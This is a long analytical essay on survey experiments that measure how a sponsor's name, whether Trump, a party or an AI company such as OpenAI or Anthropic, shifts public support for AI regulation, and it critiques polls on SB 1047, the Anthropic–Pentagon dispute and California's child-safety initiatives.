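Adding the sponsor's name reversed the partisan gap. Support for the rule was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans without the name, and 20 points higher among Republicans with it. Someone who looked only at the bottom row could miss this and report that the name made no clear difference, because with 500 people per arm, the margin on the overall change is again about 6 points.

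The average also depends on who is in the sample. In a district with seven Republicans for every three Democrats, the same two reactions would produce an average gain of 3 points. A legislator can therefore make little use of a sponsor effect for "the public" unless the pollster also reports it by party, and independents need their own row. The estimates by party are less precise, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way when each arm has 250 people from that party.

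### What names have done to other policies

Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003) is the classic evidence that a party's name can outweigh a policy's content. Cohen gave university students one of two invented welfare plans. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, plus food stamps, job training and college tuition. The harsh plan paid $250 a month for a year and a half, with few extras. Liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one when they didn't know which party backed it. Students who were told favored whatever their own party supported, and the size of the benefits hardly mattered. They also denied that the party had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents.

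That denial is a good reason not to replace an experiment with a direct question such as "Would it matter to you if Trump supported this?", because the answers show what people believe about themselves. But Cohen's subjects were students, the plans were fictional, and each party's position was unusually clear, so the result shows what a cue can do under favorable conditions rather than what it usually does.

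Stephen Nicholson found a different pattern with real politicians in *Polarizing Cues* (2012). During the 2008 presidential campaign, he asked Americans about immigration and housing policies and randomly attached Barack Obama's name, John McCain's name or no name. Naming the other party's candidate lowered people's support for a policy, while naming their own party's candidate did not raise it. The same happened with President George W. Bush, whose endorsement turned Democrats against the policy but did not change Republicans' support. Party labels had less effect than leaders' names, so an experiment that attributes a policy to "Republicans in Congress" may miss an effect that Trump's name would produce.

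Trump had, unusually, taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) used his real statements on ten of them, including the minimum wage. Some respondents were told that Trump supported the liberal position, some that he supported the conservative one, and some saw no mention of him. Republicans who move toward a conservative policy when they hear that Trump backs it may be following him or just recognizing the policy as conservative, an ambiguity found in most endorsement experiments. If they also move toward a liberal policy when he backs it, ideology can't be the reason. Some did move both ways, especially strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics, and people who called themselves conservative.

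A newer example, from trade, shows why the wording must stay fixed. In 2017, 39% of Americans told Pew that the North American Free Trade Agreement had been bad for the country. Three years later, 80% told Gallup that its replacement, which Trump had negotiated, would be good for it. *Uncertain Signals* (Ma and Miles, 2025) points out that the two agreements are remarkably similar. But these polls can't show how much of the difference was due to the sponsor, because the pollster, the question, the year and some of the terms had also changed.

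Ma and Miles ran their own experiment in March 2023, with 964 people from a volunteer panel. Everyone read about a hypothetical trade agreement with the United Kingdom. One group read nothing more, while six others also read that most Democrats in Congress, most Republicans, or most members of both parties supported or opposed it. About 80% of respondents supported the agreement. Opposition from a person's own party lowered support by 22 points, opposition from both parties lowered it by 15, and support from the other party lowered it by 10. Support from a person's own party or from both parties didn't detectably raise the figure, and neither did opposition from the other party.

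Ma and Miles think that bad signals about trade make people anxious about who will lose from it. A more mundane explanation is that support was already so high that a favorable cue had little room to raise it. They acknowledge this possibility, but respond that beliefs about whether the agreement would benefit the respondent or the country started lower and showed the same lopsided pattern. That helps their case. However, with about 140 people per group and support near 80%, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about 9 points, so a 5-point gain from a favorable name could have gone undetected.

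They repeated the test that July with 974 people and three policies: a trade agreement with Japan, an income tax cut, and looser rules on hiring workers under 16. Only the trade agreement lost detectable support, and only when a person's own party opposed it and the other party supported it. No combination of party positions produced a clear change on taxes or youth employment. However, respondents always saw trade first, so the results may differ partly because people were tired or had already noticed what the survey was doing when they reached the other two policies.

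The lopsided pattern matters for AI because many AI safety rules, including mandatory safety tests, also start with high support. A popular sponsor could add less support than an unpopular one could take away.

### Different issues, fading effects

These studies disagree about whether a friendly name helps, partly because they used different policies. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, Tappin (2023) combined a reanalysis of existing data with a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that changing the issue alone plausibly produces one-third to two-thirds as much variation as there is among the results of all the published studies. Guisinger and Saunders (2016) made a similar argument about foreign policy, where a cue's effect depends on how opinion was distributed before anyone heard it, so leaders have less opinion to change when both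 parties already agree.

An experiment on one AI rule can't establish how much Trump's name matters across AI policy, because policies such as compulsory testing, lawsuits against AI companies and a ban on a local data center differ in familiarity, existing support, and how easily people can place them on the left or the right. A researcher with money for 3,000 interviews would often learn more by trying one name on ten rules than by comparing ten names on a single rule.

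Survey experiments also usually record an opinion within seconds of showing the name. In January 2021, Tappin and Hewitt tested whether the name's effect outlasts the survey (*Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, 2021). They asked Americans about five policies, including foreign aid and single-payer health care. For each policy, they randomly chose which respondents saw Trump's and Obama's positions, which were always opposed. Three days later they invited everyone back, and 773 people completed both surveys.

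The names initially moved people's opinions toward their own side by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Three days later, an estimated 48% of that effect remained, with an interval from 10% to 84%. The effect had probably weakened, but the interval is too wide to determine by how much.

Memory of earlier answers is unlikely to explain why the effect lasted. To check this, Tappin and Hewitt randomly chose some respondents to see the names in the first survey without giving an opinion, so they had no earlier answers to repeat. The effect lasted at least as well among them.

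Their result is probably at the high end, because they chose issues on which earlier work had found at least moderate effects and they showed the leaders' photographs. The first survey also took place eight days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, when his name may have had a stronger effect than usual. Alexander Coppock, who repeated Nicholson's experiment with McCain and Obama, found a much smaller effect at first and none after ten days.

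Repetition in a real campaign could sustain the effect, but people also learn more about the policy as the campaign goes on. *Do voters follow?* reports on Norwegians whom researchers interviewed four times before, during and after the government proposed a ban on street begging in 2014. Party cues had modest effects as the proposal became prominent, and when a party changed its position, its voters did not automatically change theirs. A panel can't hold everything else constant as an experiment does, but these results still suggest caution about adding a 12-point effect from a survey to an election forecast.

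### The price of an endorsement

Late in 2025, Politico and the polling company Public First (not the American campaign group Public First Action) tried to express the value of an endorsement in money. According to Newsmax (2025), Seb Wride of Public First told Politico that it can be impossible to separate support for a policy from support for the politician who has announced it. The pollsters therefore left out the policies and showed people pairs of hypothetical bills that listed only measurable effects, such as changes in taxes, jobs or grocery costs, along with who supported or opposed each bill.

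A *conjoint experiment* is a survey in which people judge profiles, such as descriptions of bills, with several features that are each varied at random. Researchers can use it to compare the effect of a sponsor with the effect of a cost. Suppose Trump's endorsement makes a group 13 percentage points more likely to choose a bill, and each extra $10 a month in tax makes them 2 points less likely. The endorsement then offsets 13 / 2 × $10, or $65 a month in tax.

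Newsmax reported that the $65 figure was for the typical Trump voter. The poll covered 2,051 American adults from October 18 to 21, 2025. Without Trump's name, Republican voters would accept only $27 a month for a bill that Republicans endorsed. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 would pay $61 for a bill that Democrats backed, and would support a Trump-backed bill only if it cut their taxes by at least $33. The typical Trump supporter would turn down a tax cut if Trump and the Republicans opposed the bill, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Trump supporters willing to take tax hit for MAGA-endorsed policy, poll finds* (2025).

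By Newsmax's own figures, Republicans would pay $65 for their side's policies and Democrats would pay $61 for theirs, but Newsmax presented the results as evidence that Republicans would pay almost twice as much. "Almost twice" fits only if you compare $65 with $33, which are how much Trump's voters like his endorsement and how much Harris's voters dislike it. The reported margin of error of 2.2 points applies to percentages in the full sample, and Newsmax gives no margin for the dollar amounts, so it isn't clear that even the $4 gap is real.

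We also can't infer from these numbers how much Trump's name would add to support for an AI rule. Respondents who know only a bill's tax cost and its backers must judge it mostly by its backers. Some may have guessed that a Trump bill would also restrict immigration or cut regulation, and offered to pay for that. In addition, no respondent actually had to pay the $65.

### Loyalty or inference

A sponsor's name can change an answer for two main reasons. People may be following or opposing a leader regardless of what the policy contains, or they may be using the name to infer what it contains. A Democrat who likes safety testing but hears that Trump proposed it might suspect that the tests are weak or that Trump's friends will run them. This Democrat and one who opposes whatever Trump proposes would both tell the pollster that they oppose the rule, and both would contribute to the same −12.

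If people change their answers out of loyalty to a sponsor, the answers they give without seeing the sponsor's name are the better guide to what they think of the rule. But if they use the name to infer how the rule will operate, the answers they give after seeing it may be better informed, because who proposes a rule often reveals something about this.

One way to tell the readings apart is to give people the details they would otherwise have to guess. If the name then matters less, some of its effect probably came from people using it to infer those details. John Bullock did this in two experiments on health care policy, described in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). When people had a reasonable amount of information about a policy, that information affected their views at least as much as party cues did. He also found no sign that the cues stopped people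 from thinking about the policy.

In an experiment on state taxes, which its researchers described for LSE (2019), Democrats would support either a sales tax or an income tax, depending on which their party backed. They became much less willing to follow the party once they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. Party cues also had less influence on a policy that people could easily identify as liberal or conservative from the start.

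That still leaves open whether the facts mattered or whether people thought harder when they had more to read. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) tested these explanations separately in two large experiments. Information about the policy weakened the influence of party cues, while effortful thinking by itself did not. Telling respondents what a rule does is therefore a better way to reduce the sponsor effect than telling them to consider the question carefully.

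Cohen's welfare study is the main challenge to the view that detailed information stops people from relying on a sponsor's name, because his students had plenty of detail and still followed their party. But one of his later experiments suggests that this isn't just blind loyalty, since the party's position changed what people assumed the policy would do and what moral values they saw in it. The trade experiment also suggests that people weren't merely obeying, because the cues led them to look for more information. When their own party opposed the agreement or the other party supported it, people thought the agreement would benefit them less and were more likely to click on articles about trade afterward, by 11 and 9 points respectively.

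A sponsor's effect also depends on the motives people infer. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* reports three survey experiments in which people followed their party significantly less when its endorsement came with information implying that lobbyists and campaign donors were behind it. Super PACs are spending heavily on both sides of AI regulation, so "Republicans support this" could have quite a different effect from "Republicans support this after donations from the AI industry."

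The evidence fits a mixture better than either pure reading. People do draw conclusions about a policy from its backers, but their conclusions tend to suit the side they are already on, and a few facts don't remove the influence completely. For AI rules, which most people know little about, the amount of detail in the question could matter a great deal. A researcher can measure this by randomly varying two things at once, the name and the level of detail:

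| Support for the rule (%), invented | No name | With the name | Sponsor effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 70 | 58 | −12 |
| Full description of tests, penalties and enforcement | 70 | 66 | −4 |

Here the detail removes 8 points of a 12-point effect. One could reasonably attribute those 8 points largely to inference. The remaining 4 could be loyalty, or inference about something the description left out, such as whether the sponsor would enforce the rule. Asking respondents what they think the penalties are would help check this. The test needs a large sample, though. With 500 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the 8-point difference is slightly more than 8 points, so even 2,000 interviews wouldn't quite be enough to distinguish it from zero.

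### From the effect of a name back to support for the group

Will Bullock, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro used endorsement experiments for the opposite purpose in *Statistical Analysis of Endorsement Experiments* (2011). They wanted to measure support for militant groups in Pakistan, where asking directly could be dangerous and many people would refuse to answer or hide their views. So the survey asked about ordinary policies, such as a plan for polio vaccination, rather than about the militants themselves, and told some randomly chosen respondents that a particular militant group supported the policy. Higher support for the policy among those respondents suggested sympathy for the group, and lower support suggested hostility.

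A single policy gives a weak and possibly odd measurement, so the researchers combined several. They couldn't just average the percentage changes, because the same dislike of a group produces different changes on different policies. In a simplified form, their model is:

Probability of support = Φ(β(x + s) − α)

Here x is how favorable the respondent already is to policies of this kind, α is how hard this policy is to support, and β is how strongly x affects the answer. The researchers want to estimate s, the effect of the group's endorsement, which is zero when no group appears. Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%.

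The same hostility to a sponsor can take fewer percentage points off a policy that is already very popular. In the invented example, support falls from 70% to 58%, a shift of about −0.32 on this scale with β set to 1. The same shift would lower support for a policy that 95% of people support only to about 91%. A reader comparing percentages would see drops of 12 and 4 points and conclude that the sponsor hurt one policy three times as much, even though the shift in the model is the same. A name that takes 4 points off an almost universally popular AI rule may therefore do more damage to support for a less popular one.

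Running the inference backward relies on the loyalty reading, because the researchers interpret s as feeling toward the group. But if respondents use the name to guess what the policy would do, s mixes their feelings with their guesses. Someone could admire a politician and still take his endorsement of a safety rule as a sign that the rule has loopholes. A push of zero is also ambiguous, since people may be indifferent to the sponsor or may never have heard of it.

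A direct question is an easier way to measure approval of most sponsors of AI policy, since Americans readily tell pollsters what they think of Trump or the Democratic Party. The indirect method is worth its extra cost and uncertainty only where people would hesitate to answer honestly.

### Famous opinions on AI without the famous names

The closest thing to an endorsement experiment on AI is a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that had publicly opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, in a national sample and in larger samples from six states. They showed respondents statements about AI from five prominent men, in random order and without the men's names.

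| Source of the statement | What it argues | Voters who agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment" in their work | 60 |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator from Missouri | AI is "against the working man" and empowers a rich elite | 44 |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will bring enormous gains | 38 |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time | America must help its AI companies win and cut red tape | 35 |
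| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilization has created, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32 |

Of the three favorable statements, 18% of people disagreed with Altman's, 21% with Sacks's and 31% with Andreessen's. Many people therefore took no side. Net agreement was 20 points for Altman's and just 1 point for Andreessen's, although both statements are enthusiastic about AI. Toscano and Stone conclude that voters like the promise of scientific progress more than the idea that they owe it to the future to build AI. This is a fair use of masked quotations, because hiding the names gave Altman's and Andreessen's reputations much less opportunity to affect the comparison.

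However, some of the statements are easier to agree with than others. The pope's mentions moral discernment, which is hard to object to, as well as justice and reverence for life. Andreessen's requires people to rank AI against the greatest achievements of civilization. Sacks's combines support for American companies with deregulation and a large building program, and someone could favor one without the others. The pope's and Andreessen's statements differ in almost everything, so the 28-point gap between them is a poor measure of how support for AI regulation compares with support for faster development.

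Masking may also have been incomplete. Some people will have recognized Andreessen's words or guessed that a clergyman wrote about "reverence for life." This is less of a problem for statements few people had read than it would be for one of Trump's slogans.

The survey can't show what any of the names would add or subtract. In the notation used earlier, the sponsor effect for Hawley is

Y(Hawley's statement, Hawley) − Y(Hawley's statement, no name)

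and the institute measured only the average of the second part, which is 44%. If 54% had agreed with Hawley's name attached, his name would be worth 10 points. If 34% had, it would cost 10. The 44% is equally compatible with both. Randomizing the order of the quotations doesn't help, because it never changes whether people see the speaker.

Subtracting one masked result from another doesn't measure the effect of a sponsor's name either. Hawley's statement beat Sacks's by 9 points, and both men were prominent Republicans, but the gap doesn't show which of them Republicans would rather follow.

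The institute could easily have tested the effect of sponsors' names by showing half of its 6,200 respondents the quotations with the speakers named. It could then have measured each sponsor effect to within about 2.5 points before weighting. It did randomly vary party labels elsewhere in the survey, but those labels belonged to hypothetical candidates, and the question was about voting for them rather than supporting a policy.

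### The missing test of party names on AI policy

Other research on AI and partisanship is closely related but doesn't test the effect of a sponsor's name. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment scheduled to run from August to November 2026, randomly varies which part of their identity people reflect on, such as their economic position, before they divide $100 among four organizations and give their views on AI policies. The experiment can show whether thinking about oneself as a worker changes those views, but it doesn't vary which party backs a policy.

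Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on how they expect AI to affect jobs, prices and consumers. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that these beliefs line up with existing political divisions, and suggests that voters tend to adopt their chosen leaders' views. That may be right, but a survey that finds a partisan split can't establish it, because Democrats and Republicans could disagree about AI simply because they already disagreed about corporations and government.

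The effect of party names on support for AI policy may have been changing. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. AI policy lacked established party cues in those years, which made it easier for the parties to cooperate. Cooperation became harder as lobbying became better organized and AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over. The study focused on legislators rather than voters, but voters can hardly follow their party's position on AI policy until the party has taken one.

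The change makes the missing experiment harder to interpret. Once people know where Trump stands on AI, many in the masked arm will already have his position in mind, and adding his name will tell them little. The measured sponsor effect could then be close to zero because his influence had already reached both groups. A panel that recorded people's views before the news, or a question asking those in the masked arm who they think supports the rule, would help to distinguish this from a case in which his name never mattered.

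Trump's changes of tone in 2026 make a good design possible. Barber and Pope needed a president on record in both directions, and Trump now is on AI. He had said that advanced AI needs some safeguards, but by September he was calling the companies' warnings a hoax. A pollster could describe one rule on safety testing to three groups of Republicans, adding the supportive remark for one group, the dismissive remark for another and nothing for the last. With 400 Republicans in each group and support around 75%, the margin of error on each effect would be about 6 points. The pollster could use real remarks, though the cue would be a little weaker than in a standard experiment because neither remark endorses or rejects the specific rule.

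## When the sponsor is an AI company

A party's name tells most people roughly whether a policy belongs to their side. A company's name is harder to read, because an AI company understands the technology, has money at stake, and competes with other companies that the same rule would bind. Someone who learns where OpenAI stands on compulsory safety testing could reason in several ways:

| What the respondent infers | If the company supports the rule | If the company opposes it |
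|---|---|---|
| It knows the technology | The rule is workable, so support rises | The rule is badly designed, so support falls |
| It is protecting itself | The rule is weak, so support falls | The rule would really constrain it, so support rises |
| It wants rules that burden its rivals | The rule favors big companies, so support falls | The rule may help small competitors, so support could rise |

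Americans seem inclined to distrust AI companies. In the *California Likely Voter Survey*, taken before the November 2024 election, 77% backed a proposal along the lines of SB 1047, and two-thirds did not trust AI companies to focus adequately on safety. But this distrust alone doesn't establish whether naming a company would raise or lower support for a bill, since opposition from a distrusted company could raise it. A pollster who names a company should therefore also ask respondents how strict they think the rule is and who they think would gain from it.

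### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to widen the military's access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. The company kept its bans on using the models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. By early March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and Anthropic had sued.

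Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on February 25 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), support seems to fall as the questions relate more directly to Anthropic.

| Share who agree (%) | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government disagrees | 67 | 73 | 65 |
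| AI companies should be allowed to bar uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | 53 | 58 | 43 |
| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach | 47 | 57 (aware of the dispute only) | 39 (aware of the dispute only) |
| Oppose using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 45 | 57 | 29 |

The 6-point difference between 53% and 47% may not be due to Anthropic's name, because the policy changed along with it. The first question is about what companies ought to do, and the second is about what they should be free to do when the alternative is full access for the military. The third is about punishment, and someone could object to the penalty even if they thought Anthropic was wrong to refuse.

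The opposing answers are also evidence against blaming Anthropic's name for the 6-point drop in support. In the second question, 29% wanted companies to give the military full access, and in the third, 29% called the penalties necessary. The drop therefore increased the share who took neither side, not the share who opposed Anthropic. That isn't surprising, since 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

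The party figures aren't directly comparable either. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grows from 8 points to 15 and then 18, but the 18 covers only people who knew about the dispute, and they probably follow politics more closely than everyone else. The widest gap, 28 points, was on emergency laws, and ITIF's summary of that question mentions no particular company. Democrats and Republicans may have disagreed about how far the government should go rather than about Anthropic. Because the government was Trump's, the gap could still include a sponsor effect from his administration rather than from the company.

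Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) looks more like a test of the names, because the pollsters asked the same 1,541 registered voters a general and a specific question between March 8 and 12. The general question was about an unnamed company that didn't want the military to use its software for certain purposes. In response, 42% said the company should decide, 17% said the military should be able to use the technology anyway, and 23% wanted the two to compromise. The specific question described the positions of Anthropic and Hegseth, and 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth, and 21% weren't sure.

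When the second question added the names, the company's side gained 5 points and the military's side gained 14. Among people who picked one or the other, the company's share fell from 71% to 60%. One can report these results as a gain or a loss for Anthropic, but neither is a sponsor effect, because the answer options also changed. The answers to the second question add up to 99%, which leaves no room for a compromise option, so people who had wanted a compromise had to choose another answer.

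The second question also named two sponsors. Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Change Research writes that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but its own Republican figures contradict this. Hegseth serves in Trump's cabinet, and his name probably accounts for much of the 64-point gap between the parties in support for Anthropic. Some Republicans may also have objected for reasons that didn't depend on either name. A common theme in Trump voters' comments was that a company that signs a defense contract should let the government use the product freely.

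Americans for Responsible Innovation took a third approach and asked about the principles. Its president, Brad Carson, was hardly neutral, since he had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports the results of a Morning Consult survey of 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8. In the survey, 75% wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force, and 76% were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of Americans. The release does not present either result as an opinion about Anthropic, though both are close to the company's two conditions.

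ITIF's survey shows how much support for a principle can differ from support for a company in a dispute over it. In late February, 81% of Republicans said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. About two weeks later, only 14% of Republicans sided with the company that was refusing to let its models run weapons without a human making that decision. The 67-point difference can't be attributed to the names alone, because the first question is about what the limit should be and the second is largely about who should set it. A Republican could want humans in control of weapons and also want Congress or the generals, rather than a supplier, to make that rule.

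Change Research could have separated the effects of the two names by randomly assigning respondents to four versions of its second question, all with the same answer options. The company would be either "Anthropic" or "an AI company", and the other side either "Secretary Hegseth" or "the military". With 1,541 respondents, the margin of error on the average effect of each name would be about 5 points before weighting. An estimate of how much more Anthropic's name matters when Hegseth is also named would be less precise, with a margin of about 10 points.

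### Anthropic's changes to SB 1047

Anthropic's position was the subject of a poll in August 2024, when the company was asking California's lawmakers to narrow SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports what 1,000 voters thought of the changes under discussion.

| Proposed change | For the change (%) | For the bill as it stood (%) |
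|---|---|---|
| Hold companies liable only after a catastrophe, rather than enforce standards beforehand | 17 | 69 |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers | 17 | 69 |
| Remove the Frontier Model Division | 16 | 56 |
| Let companies redact their published safety plans | 25 | 51 |

The headline is about Anthropic, but the release doesn't include the questions, so readers can't tell from it whether respondents saw the company's name. If they didn't, the poll measured opinions of the changes, and the institute added the company afterward. If they did, the 17% reflects opinions of both the changes and Anthropic, and there is no comparison group to separate them.

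The answers suggest that respondents were judging the content. The release ties the liability proposal to Anthropic by name but not the whistleblower proposal, yet the two results are identical. If every question carried the name, or none did, the name also can't explain the 18-point spread in support for the existing provisions.

Respondents, however, were judging the institute's account of the changes. It described the bill attractively, as enforcing standards "before any potential harm occurs", and the alternative unattractively, as waiting for a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that liability would give developers a reason to prevent disasters without officials dictating how, and voters who heard that argument might have answered differently. Voters also gave these answers after hearing arguments for and against the bill, including the one that accused its supporters of fear-mongering. The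 poll is therefore decent evidence that Californians disliked the changes as the institute described them, but it provides no evidence about Anthropic's effect on opinion.

The company's position also changed in August. After lawmakers adopted several of the changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A survey question naming Anthropic would have given respondents one cue at the start of the month and nearly the opposite cue at the end.

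### Company names that work as party labels

Naming OpenAI as a sponsor probably divides respondents by party more now than it would have in 2024. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Axios reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by May 2026. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, and it ranked 15th overall, while OpenAI ranked 68th.

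These are points on a reputation score, not percentages of people, so they can't be used directly in a calculation about support for a policy. OpenAI's party gap is about five times the average of 2.3 points that The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) gives for the ten best-rated companies.

Anthropic's 1-point gap is further reason to suspect that Hegseth, or the Trump administration generally, caused most of the division in the Change Research poll. The timing makes this a little less certain, because people may have rated Anthropic before they had heard of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The pollsters began in December 2025 by asking 6,226 Americans which companies came to mind (Axios, 2026).

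OpenAI is a poor stand-in for the industry in a study of how "industry support" affects opinion of a rule, because its name might push Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions. Anthropic looks safer on its 2026 reputation score, but a question about the military would remind respondents of the dispute if they had followed it. Including a version that says only "a leading AI company" would help separate the effect of OpenAI's name from that of industry backing in general.

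Recognition of the companies' names varies too. Caltech researchers found that men were about 12 points more likely than women to be aware of Anthropic and 8.5 points more likely to be aware of OpenAI. Awareness of some AI companies also differed significantly by party. If a company's name seems to affect men's answers more than women's, this may be because more men have heard of the company. Asking respondents at the end of the survey whether they had heard of it would help check this, though people who know AI companies also differ in other ways from those who don't.

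### When a company's position is useful information

Arthur Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) is the classic evidence that knowing an industry's position can help voters. In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival insurance initiatives, most of them long and technical. Insurers, trial lawyers and a consumer group allied with Ralph Nader backed competing plans, and the campaigns spent more than $80 million.

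Lupia surveyed 339 voters as they left polling places in Los Angeles County. He asked how they had voted, tested what they knew about the contents of the initiatives, and asked whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each. Voters who knew little about the contents but did know where the industry stood voted much like the best-informed voters. Voters who lacked both kinds of knowledge voted differently.

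Voters evidently relied on the industry's position instead of reading the initiatives. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could guess that a plan the insurers were paying for was unlikely to provide it, but not if a masked question hid who was paying.

Lupia didn't randomly assign which voters knew the industry's position, so those who knew it may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Voters who matched well-informed voters also didn't necessarily vote correctly. The bigger difficulty for AI is that a cue is a good shortcut only if people read the motive behind it correctly. The insurers' interests were easy to guess, but an AI company might back a rule because the rule is weak, because it hurts competitors, or because the company does fear the technology.

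A survey could test whether naming the sponsor brings people closer to the opinion they would hold if they knew the details. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of one group support a child-safety rule after reading a one-sentence description, and 60% of a second group support it after reading the same sentence plus "OpenAI supports this rule". A third group reads a full and balanced account that doesn't name OpenAI. If 59% of the third group support the rule, adding the name moved average support to roughly the level that fuller information would produce. If 76% do, adding the name lowered support when fuller information would have raised it. Similar averages wouldn't prove that the same people changed their minds, so the researcher should also compare the groups by party and by what they wanted from the rule.

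California's later company-backed measures had mixed results. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from giving drivers full employment benefits, and it passed with about 59% of the vote. In 2022 Lyft was the main funder of Proposition 30, a tax on high incomes to pay for electric vehicles and wildfire prevention. Governor Newsom appeared in an advertisement that attacked it as one corporation's scheme. The Public Policy Institute of California found 55% of likely voters in favor in early September and 41% in October, and the measure lost. Exposing the sponsor may well have hurt the measure, but a popular Democratic governor delivered the message, so Democrats received a party cue along with the corporate one.

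### The child-safety initiatives of OpenAI and Common Sense Media

California nearly had a public test of an AI company as a sponsor. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of chatbots. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it. Common Sense's chief executive, Jim Steyer, filed a ballot initiative on October 22. According to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*, the initiative would have barred minors from using certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day, and set damages for harm caused by chatbots or social media.

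OpenAI responded in December with its own initiative. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026), the initiative largely repeated a law already in force, which requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to AI. Under both initiatives, the one with more yes votes would prevail, and critics saw OpenAI's as a maneuver to block stronger rules.

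Voters would have had trouble telling the two initiatives apart. The official title of the Common Sense initiative, given in Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Certain Uses of Artificial Intelligence by Minors and Smartphone Use*, starts with "Child safety requirements for artificial intelligence products" and names no sponsor. The title of the rival chatbot measure, given in Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*, starts with nearly the same phrase. This is almost exactly the situation Lupia studied, in which competing measures had similar labels and people could have inferred which was milder from the industry's position.

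On January 9, 2026, the two sponsors announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, so the contest never took place. The act would have required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits, and stop their chatbots from simulating romance with children. The attorney general would have enforced it. The joint measure dropped the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

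Comparing support before and after the merger can't measure a sponsor effect, because Common Sense's proposal gained OpenAI as a sponsor and lost some of its strictest provisions on the same day. If support had then dropped, parents could have been reacting to either change.

OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*) that Common Sense Media, the measure's other sponsor, had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Common Sense Media's announcement (2026) described the measure as "authored by Common Sense Media", while EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw it, called it OpenAI's initiative and argued that it would protect the company rather than children. Because the two groups attributed the measure differently, a pollster testing the effect of the sponsor's name would have had to decide whose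 measure it was.

Suspicion also came from the right. Blaze Media's *Why every conservative parent should be watching California right now* argued that compliance costs would crush smaller firms and leave the largest companies in control. So OpenAI's name could have reduced support for the measure in both parties, despite the company's better reputation among Republicans.

Nobody seems to have published a poll on the merged measure, with or without the sponsors named. Steyer said that Common Sense's polling showed overwhelming support across parties for stronger AI protections for children, but the KQED report gives no figures, and support for "stronger protections" isn't the same as support for this measure's text. Showing voters the same summary with OpenAI's name, Common Sense's name, both or neither would have tested Lehane's bet directly. If OpenAI's name lowered support when it appeared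 alone but not when it appeared with Common Sense's, the partnership was having the effect he hoped for.

The closest thing to such a test was accidental and involved organizations, not voters. After opponents met with Common Sense in February, the backers put the initiative on hold and turned to the Legislature, according to the encyclopedia entry *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. A coalition of that name then asked advocacy groups to endorse a list of child-safety policies. Futurism reported that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it and that groups signed on without knowing the company was involved. At least two withdrew when they found out. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling", according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

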